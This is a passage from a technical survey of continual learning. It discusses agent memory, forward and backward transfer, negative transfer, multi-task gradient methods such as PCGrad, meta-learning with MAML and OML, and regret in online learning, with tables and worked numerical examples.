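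Extra training data, rather than transfer between tasks, could also explain the positive BWT. The experimental settings give each completed task a store of 100 examples, although the model trained on only 50. If the rest were new to the model, replay gave it more data on the old tasks.

*Beyond Static Models* rates replay as needing a lot of storage and a moderate amount of computation to train, with no delay when the finished model answers. It rates added modules as needing moderate storage and little computation to train, but slightly slower to use. Storage is a minor problem for short texts, since Meng and colleagues needed about 3 megabytes of examples for 15 tasks. They compare this with about 130 megabytes for a library of separate adapters, but TSR also keeps a copy of its adapter for each task, so its total is closer to the larger figure. Privacy may be a harder obstacle, because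 some organisations aren't allowed to keep the examples.

### Agents that keep notes

A language-model agent works on a task in steps, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Without any change to its weights, it can save a record of what it did, or a short lesson from it, and read that before a later task. In an early example, *CLIN* (2023), a written memory raised an agent's score on new tasks in a simulated science laboratory by 13 points before the agent had practised them, and by another 7 points as it kept updating the memory.

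*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) defines both directions of transfer for such agents. The agent works through 200 cases of task A and then 200 of task B, saving its experience as it goes. Forward transfer is its success rate on B minus the success rate of an agent whose memory comes from B alone. Backward transfer is its success rate on A at the end minus the success rate of an agent whose memory comes from A alone.

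The experiments used two text-based environments, a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid of rooms (BabyAI). Some agents stored full records of their actions, and others stored general lessons, either grouped by case or kept as separate notes.

| Environment and memory | Success on B with memory of B only | With memory of A and B | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, full records | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 |
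| Household, bundled lessons | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| Rooms, full records | 53.5% | 46.0% | −7.5 |
| Rooms, bundled lessons | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 |
| Rooms, separate lessons | 32.0% | 47.0% | +15.0 |

Full records can mislead an agent when two tasks look alike. In the household tasks, task A was to put an object somewhere, and task B was to put a *clean* object there, so records from A left out the cleaning step. Using them lowered success by 26.1 points on the cases that the agent couldn't solve without memory, but raised it by 4.6 points on the rest.

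The choice of reference model matters as much for memory as it does for weights. In the household, the two kinds of memory have forward transfer of opposite signs but almost the same final success rate. The agent with the largest score in the table, +15.0, still did worse than an agent with no memory, which succeeded in 49 per cent of cases. The first agent's notes on task B had lowered its success rate so much that adding notes on task A mostly reversed the drop. With 100 test cases and two runs per condition, differences of a few points could be noise.

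### Gains and losses over a longer stream

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LifeMem*, tested agents across ten environments, from web shopping to data analysis. Their method groups past solutions by the procedure they follow and writes a general skill for each group. When a new case arrives, the agent reads the most similar solutions from the same environment together with the related skills. They measure backward transfer as a relative change, averaged over all the tasks except the last:

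[R(T,j) − R(j,j)] / R(j,j)

In the three-task example, this gives −22 per cent for task 1 and +2 per cent for task 2, an average of −10 per cent. The division gives great weight to tasks with low scores. If accuracy rises from 10 to 15 per cent on one task and falls from 80 to 75 per cent on another, the average is about +22 per cent, though the mean accuracy hasn't changed.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini: final score | Backward transfer | Qwen3-32B: final score | Backward transfer |
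|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.8 | – | 34.0 | – |
| Synapse, which retrieves past solutions | 39.2 | −7.0% | 42.0 | −2.2% |
| ExpeL, which extracts lessons | 41.9 | +3.1% | 43.3 | −1.2% |
| AutoSkill, which extracts skills | 33.2 | −8.5% | 35.8 | −6.2% |
| LifeMem | 44.1 | +5.7% | 46.5 | +6.7% |

Most of LifeMem's gain over no memory comes from the stored solutions. With GPT-4o-mini, the solutions alone raised the score to 42.8, and the skills added 1.3 points. Many of the solutions came from existing datasets or from the stronger model GPT-4.1, so the agent was learning largely from the work of people and other models. Shuffling the cases in the stream instead of grouping similar tasks lowered the final score from 44.1 to 39.6.

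Qiu and colleagues also report zero-shot transfer to tasks without any stored solutions. On a fact-checking task, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.40 without memory to 0.49, and on airline customer service from 0.32 to 0.38. (The list of training data includes the airline task, although the text describes it as unseen, so the second result is uncertain.)

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, use a different comparison. They run each system twice on the same series of problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The normalised gain is

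(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

This measure has the same form as forward transfer in Continual World and is just as sensitive when the reference score is already high. In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose columns have obscure names, and earns more for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

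| System | Normalised gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in its prompt | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with Mem0, which retrieves relevant notes | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4, full history in its prompt | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 with ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | $62.8 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for the best result, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 and the plain history score almost the same, and both have uncertainties of at least 5.9 points. The series are also only tens of problems long, which favours keeping the whole history.

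The benchmark doesn't retest earlier problems, so it doesn't measure backward transfer in the usual sense. It divides the gain into "plasticity" and "stability". Stability is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, before the agent has had any feedback there. By the definitions used above, this is closer to zero-shot forward transfer than to retention.

A benchmark may also fail to distinguish memory systems because little of what is learned on one task helps with another. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, in *AGENTCL* (2026), criticise "naive" streams for this reason. They compare these with compositional streams, designed so that later tasks can reuse earlier experience, and find that the naive streams barely distinguish between memory designs. Non-agent benchmarks have the same problem when they lack headroom or related tasks.

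Memory also gives a model more text to read, which can change its behaviour whether or not the text is relevant. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends tests that separate the effect of memory from that of a longer prompt or extra computation. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) has a suitable control for research agents, comparing notes matched to the task with shuffled notes and with no notes. On four energy-system tasks, matched notes gave Opus and GPT-5.6-Sol almost no gain over no notes.

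### Backward transfer when only retrieval changes

If an agent's weights are frozen and its notes are never deleted or rewritten, it still has everything it knew about task A after task B. Backward transfer then measures how the added notes change what the agent reads when it returns to A. A perfect retrieval system could ignore the new notes whenever they would do harm, so any loss comes from retrieving the wrong notes. Removing the new notes would restore the earlier success rate, apart from random variation, but changes to a network's weights cannot be undone so simply.

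Hu and colleagues found a loss of this kind in the agent with a forward transfer of +15, whose success on task A fell by 10 points after it learned task B. Task B had filled the memory with nearly identical advice about searching a grid, and searches for help with task A often returned that advice. The older notes had become harder to retrieve, much like the facts that Zheng, Cai and colleagues' language model still held but could no longer produce. With lessons bundled by case, the same sequence of tasks caused no loss.

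The added notes can also improve performance on earlier tasks. When the agents in the grid of rooms learned the tasks in the opposite order, bundled lessons from the later task raised success on the earlier one by about 3 points. A frozen column in a Progressive Network cannot improve this way because it has no access to anything learned later.

Many memory systems, however, rewrite their notes. An agent that keeps a single notepad may replace a correct rule with one that fits only the latest task, so the correct rule is gone rather than just hard to retrieve. To check for this, a developer can save a copy of the memory after each task, then retest the agent on an earlier task, once with the old copy and once with only the old notes that remain in the current memory. If success recovers only with the old copy, the rewriting caused the loss.

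*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests the effect of retrieval alone in a code-repair experiment, keeping the stored skills the same and changing only which ones the agent could read. When the agent could read only skills from the current family of tasks, average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816. Over 27 further streams, agents restricted in this way scored 0.063 higher than agents with a memory shared by all families and 0.055 higher than agents that never updated their memory. Sharing memory across families was therefore slightly worse than never updating it. Restricting retrieval prevents interference between families but, like using separate networks, it also prevents one family from helping another.

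## Transfer learning and multi-task learning

Agents can do better or worse when they share notes between families of tasks, and so can models trained on data from several tasks. In transfer learning, a developer uses data or a trained model from one or more source tasks to improve performance on a target task. In multi-task learning, a developer trains one model on several tasks at once and wants it to do well on all of them.

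### Only the target task counts

*Bayesian Transfer Learning* (Suder, Xu and Dunson, 2023) defines transfer learning by its aim, a better model of the target task. The learner can use either the source data or a model already trained on them. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network is the most familiar example. *Sharing-to-learn and learning-to-share* (Upadhyay, Phlypo and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower definition, in which the learner no longer has access to the source data when it starts the target task. Under the broader definition, an algorithm may train on source and target data together, so "forward" means from source to target and not necessarily from earlier to later.

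Either way, transfer learning is scored only on the target task. When Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights of LLaVA-OneVision on new skills, accuracy on other benchmarks fell by almost as much as the new skills improved. A transfer-learning study of the same model could report the gain and leave out the loss. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) note in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* that transfer-learning methods generally aren't designed to benefit the source tasks. This is reasonable if the developer keeps a copy of the original model for those tasks, but not when one model has to do both jobs. Suder and colleagues describe continual learning as an attempt to remedy the forgetting that transfer learning causes.

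### Defining negative transfer

Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005), in *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, showed early on that source data can hurt. The task was to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation, given their calendar, their relationship to the inviter and the details of the request. Twenty-one people, 8 from a military exercise and 13 from universities, each supplied between 99 and 400 examples. One person served as the target, with only 2 to 32 training examples, and one or more others served as the source.

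The algorithm fitted a separate simple model to each person. It initially assumed that the two models had similar parameters, but could relax this assumption where the data contradicted it. It did better than a model trained on the target person alone when the source person was similar to the target, and worse when the two were too dissimilar. Both effects shrank with more target examples.

To say that source data made a model worse, we need a reference model to compare it with. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) shows why two obvious comparisons fail. If we compare the best possible algorithm that has the source data with the best possible one that lacks them, negative transfer can never occur, because an algorithm can always ignore the source. If we instead compare the algorithm we are actually using with the best possible one that lacks the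 source data, a weak algorithm that ignores the source would count as negative transfer, even though nothing transferred.

They therefore compare an algorithm with itself. If A is the algorithm, S the source data, T the target data and R the expected error on the target task, the negative transfer gap is

NTG = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T))

The second term is the error of the same algorithm without any source data. Negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive, so the gap has the opposite sign to FWT. Apart from the sign, it is a form of learning-time forward transfer with a strict rule for choosing the reference model.

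The rule doesn't fully specify the reference model, because some algorithms can't run without labelled source data and someone has to decide what their source-free version should be. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, point out that the gap can't be calculated when the target task has no labelled data, because the reference model has nothing to train on. Wang and colleagues do report gaps for that case, but their reference model's predictions are only guesses.

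### What changes the sign

Wang and colleagues tested how the gap depends on the difference between source and target, the amount of labelled target data, and the transfer algorithm. In one experiment, the source was product photographs from Amazon and the target was photographs of the same 31 kinds of object taken with a good camera. They made the source less useful by adding noise or distortions to a fraction of its images and, independently, assigning random labels to the same fraction.

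The algorithm, DANN, trains a classifier on both sets while pushing the network towards features that don't reveal which set an image came from. The table shows the negative transfer gap in percentage points of accuracy, so positive numbers mean using the source lowered accuracy.

| Share of target training images with labels | Accuracy without the source | Clean source | 30% corrupted | 70% corrupted | 90% corrupted |
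|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3% | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | about 50% | −28.4 | −4.4 | +1.2 | +18.4 |
| 30% | about 79% | −1.5 | +6.5 | +8.9 | +28.4 |
| 50% | about 89% | +4.6 | +12.1 | +18.8 | +23.2 |

In the top row, even a badly corrupted source helps, because the alternative is to guess among 31 objects. In the bottom row, even the clean Amazon photographs do harm. The same source can therefore be a great help or a hindrance, depending on how well the learner could do without it. (Both versions started from a network pre-trained on a large collection of photographs, so the gap measures only what the Amazon images added.)

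Wrong labels seem to matter more than poor images. In a test with a source very similar to the target, DANN showed no negative transfer when every source image was distorted but correctly labelled. With 30 per cent of the target images labelled, the gap was −6.5, where a positive gap indicates negative transfer. It was +1.8 when 70 per cent of the source images were distorted and 70 per cent had random labels.

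These results appear to contradict those of Rosenstein and colleagues, who found that negative transfer faded as target data increased, but the algorithms probably explain the difference. The algorithm for predicting meetings could learn from the target examples that two people differed, and then rely less on the source. DANN weights every source image equally however much target data it has, while the reference model keeps improving. When Wang and colleagues added a gate that weights each source example by its estimated plausibility in the target set, the gap at 90 per cent corruption and 30 per cent labels fell from +28.4 to −0.9. With the gate, more target data mostly moved the gap towards zero, as in the 2005 experiment.

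A theoretical bound that Zhang and colleagues quote helps explain the role of dissimilarity. For any model h,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ

where d measures how far the inputs of the two tasks differ and λ is a constant that depends on the problem. A model that does well on the source is thus guaranteed to do well on the target only if d and λ are both small. This is only an upper limit, so a large difference between the tasks allows negative transfer but doesn't imply it. Zhang and colleagues also list noisy source data and noisy or changing target data as possible causes.

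Pre-trained language models show a similar dependence on the reference model. In 2026, Meng and colleagues found that an earlier task helped less when there was more target data or the model was larger. Larger pre-trained models already do better without the source task, so training on it adds less. Hernandez and colleagues found that pre-training on text harmed small models that had plenty of Python code to train on, another case where the target data were sufficient by themselves.

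### Training all the tasks together

Multi-task learning usually trains one network to reduce the sum of the tasks' losses. The tasks typically share most of the weights, and each has a small output section of its own. One advantage is speed, because a self-driving car, for example, can run one network instead of several to find pedestrians and estimate distances.

In multi-task learning, all the tasks train together, so transfer has no direction in time and the terms "forward" and "backward" don't apply. Training on one task can still improve or harm performance on another. A developer can measure the effect of task A on task B by training one network on both tasks and another on B alone, then comparing their performance on B. Swapping the tasks gives the effect of B on A, which can have the opposite sign.

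Standley and colleagues measured such effects with photographs of indoor scenes. Their tasks included segmentation (labelling each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to), surface normals (estimating which way each surface faces) and edge detection. The table compares networks trained on two tasks with separate networks that each had half the computing budget.

| Task measured | Trained together with | Small network | Larger network | Larger network, 5% of the data |
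|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Surface normals | +8.5% | +10.8% | +8.3% |
| Surface normals | Segmentation | −11.3% | −2.8% | −6.0% |
| Edges | Segmentation | −34.6% | +27.8% | −21.9% |
| Average over all 20 combinations | | −1.2% | +13.5% | +2.6% |

Learning to predict surface normals improved segmentation in all three settings, but learning segmentation always made surface normal predictions worse. Standley and colleagues suggest that surface normals are good training for other tasks because they stay constant across a flat surface and change at its edges. Segmentation may help other tasks less while taking up part of the shared network.

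This asymmetry can't come from single small training steps, because the inner product of the two tasks' gradients is the same in both directions. It has to build up over training, through the features the network learns and the tasks' competition for its limited capacity.

Standley and colleagues found no correlation between the effects in the small network and those in the larger one. The average benefit of multi-task learning was much smaller with 5 per cent of the data, although it is often expected to help most when data are scarce, because the tasks can pool their data. They also found no correlation between these effects and published measurements of how well the same tasks transfer in sequence. That comparison covers only ten pairs of tasks in each setting, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Still, it gives developers little reason to assume that a task that works well as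 a source for fine-tuning will also work well in joint training.

The choice of reference model matters as much in multi-task learning as in sequential learning. Training the small network on all five tasks together gave results 19 per cent worse than training five separate networks of the same size, but 0.3 per cent better than training five networks with a fifth of the computing time each. The second comparison is appropriate if computing time is fixed. The first better shows how much the tasks harm each other's results, though it also includes the harm from fitting five tasks into one network.

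### Choosing which tasks to group

If some tasks help each other and others don't, a developer can divide them among a few networks. Standley and colleagues trained one network on each of the 31 possible combinations of their five tasks, then searched for the set of networks with the lowest total loss within a given computing budget. In the setting with the small network, the best set with half the budget of five full-size networks outperformed those five.

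Some of the chosen networks included a task only for its effect on the others. One solution used two networks trained on surface normals along with other tasks, but took its surface normal predictions from a third network trained on that task alone. The other tasks could then benefit from this asymmetric transfer without making the surface normal predictions worse.

The number of combinations doubles with every added task, so training them all soon becomes too expensive. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, estimate the effects from a single training run on all the tasks. At regular intervals, they take a trial step on the shared weights for task i alone and calculate its affinity for task j:

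affinity of i for j = 1 − (loss on j after the step) / (loss on j before it)

If the step lowers the loss on task j from 0.50 to 0.49, the affinity is 0.02. The method averages these values over the run, then chooses groups in which each task has partners with a high affinity for it.

On five indoor-scene tasks, the chosen groups had a 10.0 per cent lower test loss than a single network trained on all five. The groups used two or three networks of that size, so they had more weights in total. The extra weights don't seem to explain the gain, because the chosen groups also beat random groups by 9.5 per cent. However, they beat separate networks for each task by only 1.5 per cent. Most of the improvement over joint training therefore came from separating tasks that harmed each other, and relatively little came from grouping tasks that helped each other.

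The best groups also depend on training settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Fifty and colleagues took nine tasks in recognising facial features and trained networks on all 511 possible combinations, under three sets of settings. At the normal learning rate, the groups that had been best with a doubled rate were 1.2 to 3.2 per cent less accurate than the best groups. For groups chosen with a halved batch size, the drop was 0.3 to 1.9 per cent. A table of which tasks help each other is therefore valid only for the network and training procedure that produced it.

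### Gradient surgery

A developer can change how the gradients of conflicting tasks combine instead of separating the tasks. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCGrad for this purpose. When the gradients of two tasks have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other.

PCGrad corrects each gradient in the same way that GEM does when a new task conflicts with a single earlier one. With more tasks, GEM solves one optimisation problem that covers all the earlier tasks, while PCGrad goes through the other tasks one at a time in random order. PCGrad also has no earlier tasks to protect, so it adjusts every task's gradient and then adds up the results.

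Suppose task A has the gradient (4, 2) and task B has (−2, 1). Their inner product is −6, so PCGrad adds 1.2 times B's gradient to A's, which gives (1.6, 3.2), and 0.3 times A's original gradient to B's, which gives (−0.8, 1.6).

| Method | Combined gradient | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 3) | −0.140 | +0.010 |
| PCGrad | (0.8, 4.8) | −0.128 | −0.032 |

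With the plain sum, the larger gradient wins and B gets worse. With PCGrad, both tasks improve.

Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves steeply. A step then improves the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than one would estimate from the gradients. They don't consider conflict harmful by itself, since a small enough step using the plain sum of the gradients still lowers the total loss.

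PCGrad's most striking results came from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot tasks. One agent trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in a smaller set and about 70 per cent of the tasks in a set of 50. With ordinary joint training, agents learned fewer than half the tasks in either set. Training a separate agent for each task eventually worked as well as PCGrad, but took about 2 million more steps of experience on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger one.

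### Does plain joint training do as well?

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, suspected that earlier comparisons had used a poor version of plain joint training. They tested PCGrad and several similar methods against the plain sum of losses on three image benchmarks and on the Meta-World robot tasks, and trained the plain version with techniques that are standard in single-task training. For images, they penalized large weights, randomly switched off units during training, and stopped before the network began to fit peculiarities of the training examples. For the robot tasks, they kept more past experience and put the rewards of different tasks on a common scale.

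None of the specialised methods was consistently better than the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. One run took more than a week with PCGrad and about 15 hours with the plain sum. Some comparisons used only three runs per method, which may be too few to detect small advantages. Kurin and colleagues don't rule out that the specialised methods work better on other problems.

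They suggest that these methods work mainly by reducing overfitting. Earlier results from Fifty and colleagues fit this explanation. In their experiments, PCGrad and two related methods clearly beat plain joint training after a fixed 100 rounds, but the advantage disappeared when they limited overfitting by keeping the weights from the round with the lowest validation loss.

Kurin and colleagues also prove that PCGrad amounts to changing the weight of each task's loss from step to step. In the example above, its combined gradient is exactly 1.3 times A's gradient plus 2.2 times B's, so multiplying the two losses by these numbers would give the same step. This fits a result they cite from Derrick Xin and colleagues, who matched the specialised methods by tuning fixed loss weights. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) raises a more theoretical objection, that PCGrad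 has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to say in general where training will end up.

Task gradients do conflict, and a method that removes the conflicts can improve on a badly tuned baseline, but the evidence that removing them is necessary is much weaker. Grouping has to be tested differently, because it changes which tasks share weights as well as how fast each one learns. Fifty and colleagues found that their groups did better than PCGrad applied to all tasks together.

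### Joint training as an upper bound

Papers on continual learning usually report the score of a network trained on all the tasks together as an upper bound. Joint training has all the data throughout, so a learner that gets the tasks one at a time seems unlikely to beat it. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) describes the typical outcome, in which a jointly trained network performs well on every task and a sequentially trained one only on the recent tasks. In the digit experiments of van de Ven and colleagues, joint training performed best in all three settings. Its lead was largest when the network had to tell apart digits from different tasks, which it can be trained to do directly only when it has data from those tasks together.

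*The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) proves the bound, assuming that a single set of weights minimises the loss on every task. Those weights also minimise any weighted sum of the task losses, and no learner can achieve a lower loss on any task. The earlier two-weight example of forgetting satisfies this assumption because the weights (1, 1) solve both tasks.

When no single set of weights minimizes the loss on every task, joint training results in a compromise. For example, a model with a single weight x might have a loss of (x − 1)²/2 on task A and (x + 1)²/2 on task B. Joint training ends at x = 0, with a loss of 0.5 on each task. Training on A and then B ends at x = −1, with a loss of 2 on A and 0 on B. Sequential training has a higher total loss but a lower loss on B, so the joint result is a lower bound on the total loss but not on the loss for each task.

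Even the limit on the sum applies only to training loss, not to test accuracy, and only if both learners use the same network and joint training finds the best weights. A continual learner may also have advantages that the joint learner lacks, such as extra weights for each task or more careful tuning.

Wu, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?*, give an example in which learning tasks in sequence works better than learning them together. Every task used the same unlabelled photographs, and the learner had to find features that stay the same under one kind of change: cropping, flipping, altering the colours, adding noise or removing the colour. To limit forgetting, the continual learner kept a copy of its previous version and had to learn new features from which it could still predict the old ones. They then trained a simple classifier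 on the final features and measured how well it recognised the objects.

On CIFAR-10, joint training on all five tasks reached 50.6 per cent. With the same total number of passes over the data, the continual learner reached between 52.2 and 60.9 per cent, depending on the order of the tasks. The continual learner also did better on CIFAR-100, but on handwritten digits both approaches scored about 99 per cent.

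One task, colour removal, accounts for much of the difference. Joint training on the other four tasks reached 59.6 per cent, and adding colour removal lowered this by 9 points. When the continual learner was trained on colour removal last, its score fell by about 1 point or less. Only one of the five task orders beat joint training on the other four tasks. So the advantage of sequential training came mostly from limiting the harm from colour removal, which a developer could also have avoided by leaving that task out. Wu and colleagues measured one final ability, not performance on each of the five tasks, so the result doesn't show that sequential learning retained all of them better.

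Reinforcement learning provides another exception. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls joint training a "soft upper bound" and reports a continual method that outperformed its multi-task version on high-dimensional problems. Among recent studies of language models, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* found joint and sequential training about equal, and *CLASS-IT* found sequential training better.

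A jointly trained model is therefore better described as a reference than as a bound, and its score depends on which tasks it includes, how large the network is and how well the developer tuned it. This dependence also affects measures that use the joint model as a baseline. Chaudhry and colleagues, for example, count a continual learner's advantage over a jointly trained model as positive forward transfer. If the joint model suffers from negative transfer between its tasks, the continual learner can outperform it even when the earlier tasks did not help.

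## Meta-learning and online learning

Meta-learning prepares a model to learn new tasks quickly, whereas joint training produces one model for a fixed set of tasks. Forward transfer is therefore the explicit goal of meta-learning. Online learning scores a learner on a stream of predictions, each made before the learner sees the right answer. In both fields, a learner can score well and still forget earlier tasks, because the usual tests don't measure performance on those tasks again.

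### The two loops of MAML

The best-known meta-learning method is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It needs a large collection of small, related tasks, such as telling five kinds of object apart after seeing one photograph of each. Training consists of two nested loops:

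- **Inner loop:** Starting from shared weights θ, the network takes one or a few ordinary gradient steps on a handful of examples from task i.
- **Outer loop:** The method measures the loss of the adapted network on *new* examples of task i, and then changes θ so that this loss falls on average over many tasks.

With a single inner step of size α, MAML looks for the θ that minimises

Σ L_i(θ − α∇L_i(θ))

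where ∇L_i is the gradient of task i's loss. Ordinary joint training minimises Σ L_i(θ), the loss *before* any adaptation, and the two goals can lead to very different weights. Suppose a model has a single weight x, with a loss of (x − 1)²/2 on task A and 2(x + 1)² on task B, and takes one step of size 0.2 on whichever task it meets.

| Starting weight | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
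|---|---|---|
| −0.6 (best for joint training) | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| +0.6 (best for MAML) | 5.20 | 0.26 |

Task B's loss is so steep that one gradient step corrects most of the error, and starting far from B's solution therefore does little harm. As a result, MAML starts close to task A's solution. Compared with the jointly trained model, MAML has negative forward transfer before training on the new task and positive forward transfer afterward.

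Finn and colleagues tested MAML on photographs of 24 kinds of object that were not in its training data. Each task had five classes, so random guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time.

| Method | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, then fine-tuning | 28.9% | 49.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 41.1% | 51.0% |
| MAML | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| MAML without second derivatives | 48.1% | 63.2% |

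The outer loop has to work out how a change in θ would alter the result of the inner step, which requires second derivatives of the loss. Leaving them out made the computation about a third faster and hardly changed the accuracy. (The replay method of Riemer and colleagues uses a similar shortcut to favour aligned gradients.)

MAML normally has all its training tasks available at once, and it assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution. Each test task starts from a fresh copy of the learned initialization θ, so adapting to one task can't affect another, and there is no backward transfer to measure.

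### Putting forgetting into the outer loop

Javed and White (2019) changed what the two loops do in their method OML, introduced in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*. In the inner loop, the network learns a whole sequence of classes, one example at a time. The outer loss is then computed on data from the entire sequence, so it is low only if the network has learned the last class without forgetting the first. Training can therefore reduce forgetting directly.

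When Javed and White let the inner loop change every weight, the network did poorly even with good starting weights. They therefore split it into an encoder, which turns an image into features, and a few final layers, which turn the features into an answer. Only the outer loop changes the encoder, which stays fixed when the network later learns a new sequence.

OML was tested on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. The encoder trained on 963 characters, and the test sequences came from the other 660. The table shows accuracy on new drawings after the network had learned 50 characters from 15 drawings each.

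| How the network learned the 50 characters | Ordinary network | Pre-trained encoder | OML encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 4.6% | 21.2% | 64.7% |
| One after another, with EWC | 5.1% | 18.7% | 64.4% |
| One after another, with MER and 200 stored examples | 54.9% | 62.8% | 76.0% |
| In shuffled order | 54.0% | 54.3% | 75.1% |

The ordinary network had also trained on the first 963 characters, but it kept updating all its weights. Plain sequential training with an OML encoder outperformed all the other methods without one.

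The last row helps separate forgetting from ease of learning, because shuffling removes the effect of order. OML beat the pre-trained encoder by about 44 points on sequential data and 21 on shuffled data. So nearly half of its advantage on sequential data seems to come from features that make new characters easier to learn, and the rest from less forgetting.

OML's features were also sparse, although its objective did not explicitly encourage sparsity. On average, an image activated 3.8 per cent of the encoder's output units, compared with 38 per cent after ordinary pre-training. Because so few units are active, a training step on one character changes few of the weights that other characters depend on.

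The encoder, however, learned in a separate phase with all 963 characters available in any order, and it could not improve afterwards. Javed and White describe learning such an encoder without a separate phase as an important next step.

### Longer sequences and unfamiliar tasks

The advantage of a meta-learned encoder can shrink when the test differs from earlier ones. *Learning to Continually Learn* (2020) extended the test to a sequence of 600 characters, three times the longest in the OML experiments. On this test, OML recognised 18.2 per cent of new drawings, a variant of OML recognised 44.2 per cent, and the paper's own method, ANML, recognised 63.8 per cent. As Son, Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning*, ANML adds a second network that multiplies each of the encoder's features by a number between 0 and 1. The second network can therefore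 turn features up or down for each image.

A longer sequence of characters from the same collection is still a fairly mild change. Javed and White also tried photographs, but they first trained a new encoder on other photographs. Neither paper shows how well an encoder trained on handwriting would protect against forgetting when the network learns to recognise animals. The experiments support no more than Son and colleagues' description of meta-learning as producing learners for new problems that *share characteristics* with the training problems.

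### Online learning and regret

In online learning, each round has the same steps. The learner makes a prediction, sees the right answer, suffers a loss if it was wrong, and updates itself. Its score is its regret, which Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) define in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* as

regret = (learner's total loss) − (comparator's total loss)

The comparator is a predictor, or a sequence of predictors, that we pick in hindsight. The classic choice is the single predictor that would have done best over the whole stream. If conditions change, even the best fixed predictor may be poor, so theorists also compare the learner with a predictor that changes over time.

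For example, suppose a learner makes one forecast a day for 40 days. Rule A is right on days 1–10 and 21–30, and rule B is right on days 11–20 and 31–40. Each rule is wrong on all other days. The best fixed rule makes 20 mistakes, while switching between the rules every ten days, starting with A, makes none.

| Learner | Mistakes | Regret against the best fixed rule | Regret against the best changing rule |
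|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 3 mistakes learning rule A, then never changes | 23 | +3 | +23 |
| Makes 3 mistakes in every period, relearning each rule | 12 | −8 | +12 |
| Makes 3 mistakes on a new rule but only 1 on a returning one | 8 | −12 | +8 |

Even the learner that never adapts has low regret against the best fixed rule, but a learner must adapt quickly to have low regret against the changing rule. Memory saves the third learner four mistakes, but only because the old rules come back. If the four periods had four different rules, the second and third learners would both make 12 mistakes.

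A continual learning benchmark would retest rule A at the end whether or not it was still in use. Regret counts only the predictions the learner has to make on the stream, so it doesn't penalise a learner for forgetting something it never needs again.

Regret resembles learning-time forward transfer because it depends on the learner's total loss, which is the area under its error curve. However, forward transfer compares the learner with one that starts from scratch, while regret compares it with one that already has the best answers in hindsight. Low regret therefore doesn't show that earlier tasks helped. To find out whether they did, we can subtract the regret of a learner that starts afresh on every task from the original learner's regret. *Meta-strategy for Learning Tuning Parameters with Guarantees* (2021) makes this kind of comparison with theoretical bounds and identifies settings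 where meta-learning improves on learning each task in isolation.

### How much memory can save

No learner can guarantee low regret against a comparator that changes without limit. Theorists therefore limit the comparator to k switches among m different predictors. If m is much smaller than k, most switches return to a predictor that was good before.

Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, study learners that choose among n ready-made predictors, called experts. The learner gives each expert a weight and reduces it whenever the expert does badly. If a once-good expert does badly for a long time, its weight falls close to zero, and the learner is slow to use it again. An older algorithm, Fixed-Share, prevents this by giving every expert a small equal share of the weight in each round. Algorithms with memory instead mix in some of the past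 weights, which favours experts that did well before.

The theoretical limits on regret show how much this can help. Apart from small terms and a constant factor, they are

without memory: (k + 1) ln n + k ln[(T − 1)/k]

with ideal memory: m ln n + (k − m + 1) ln m + k ln[(T − 1)/k]

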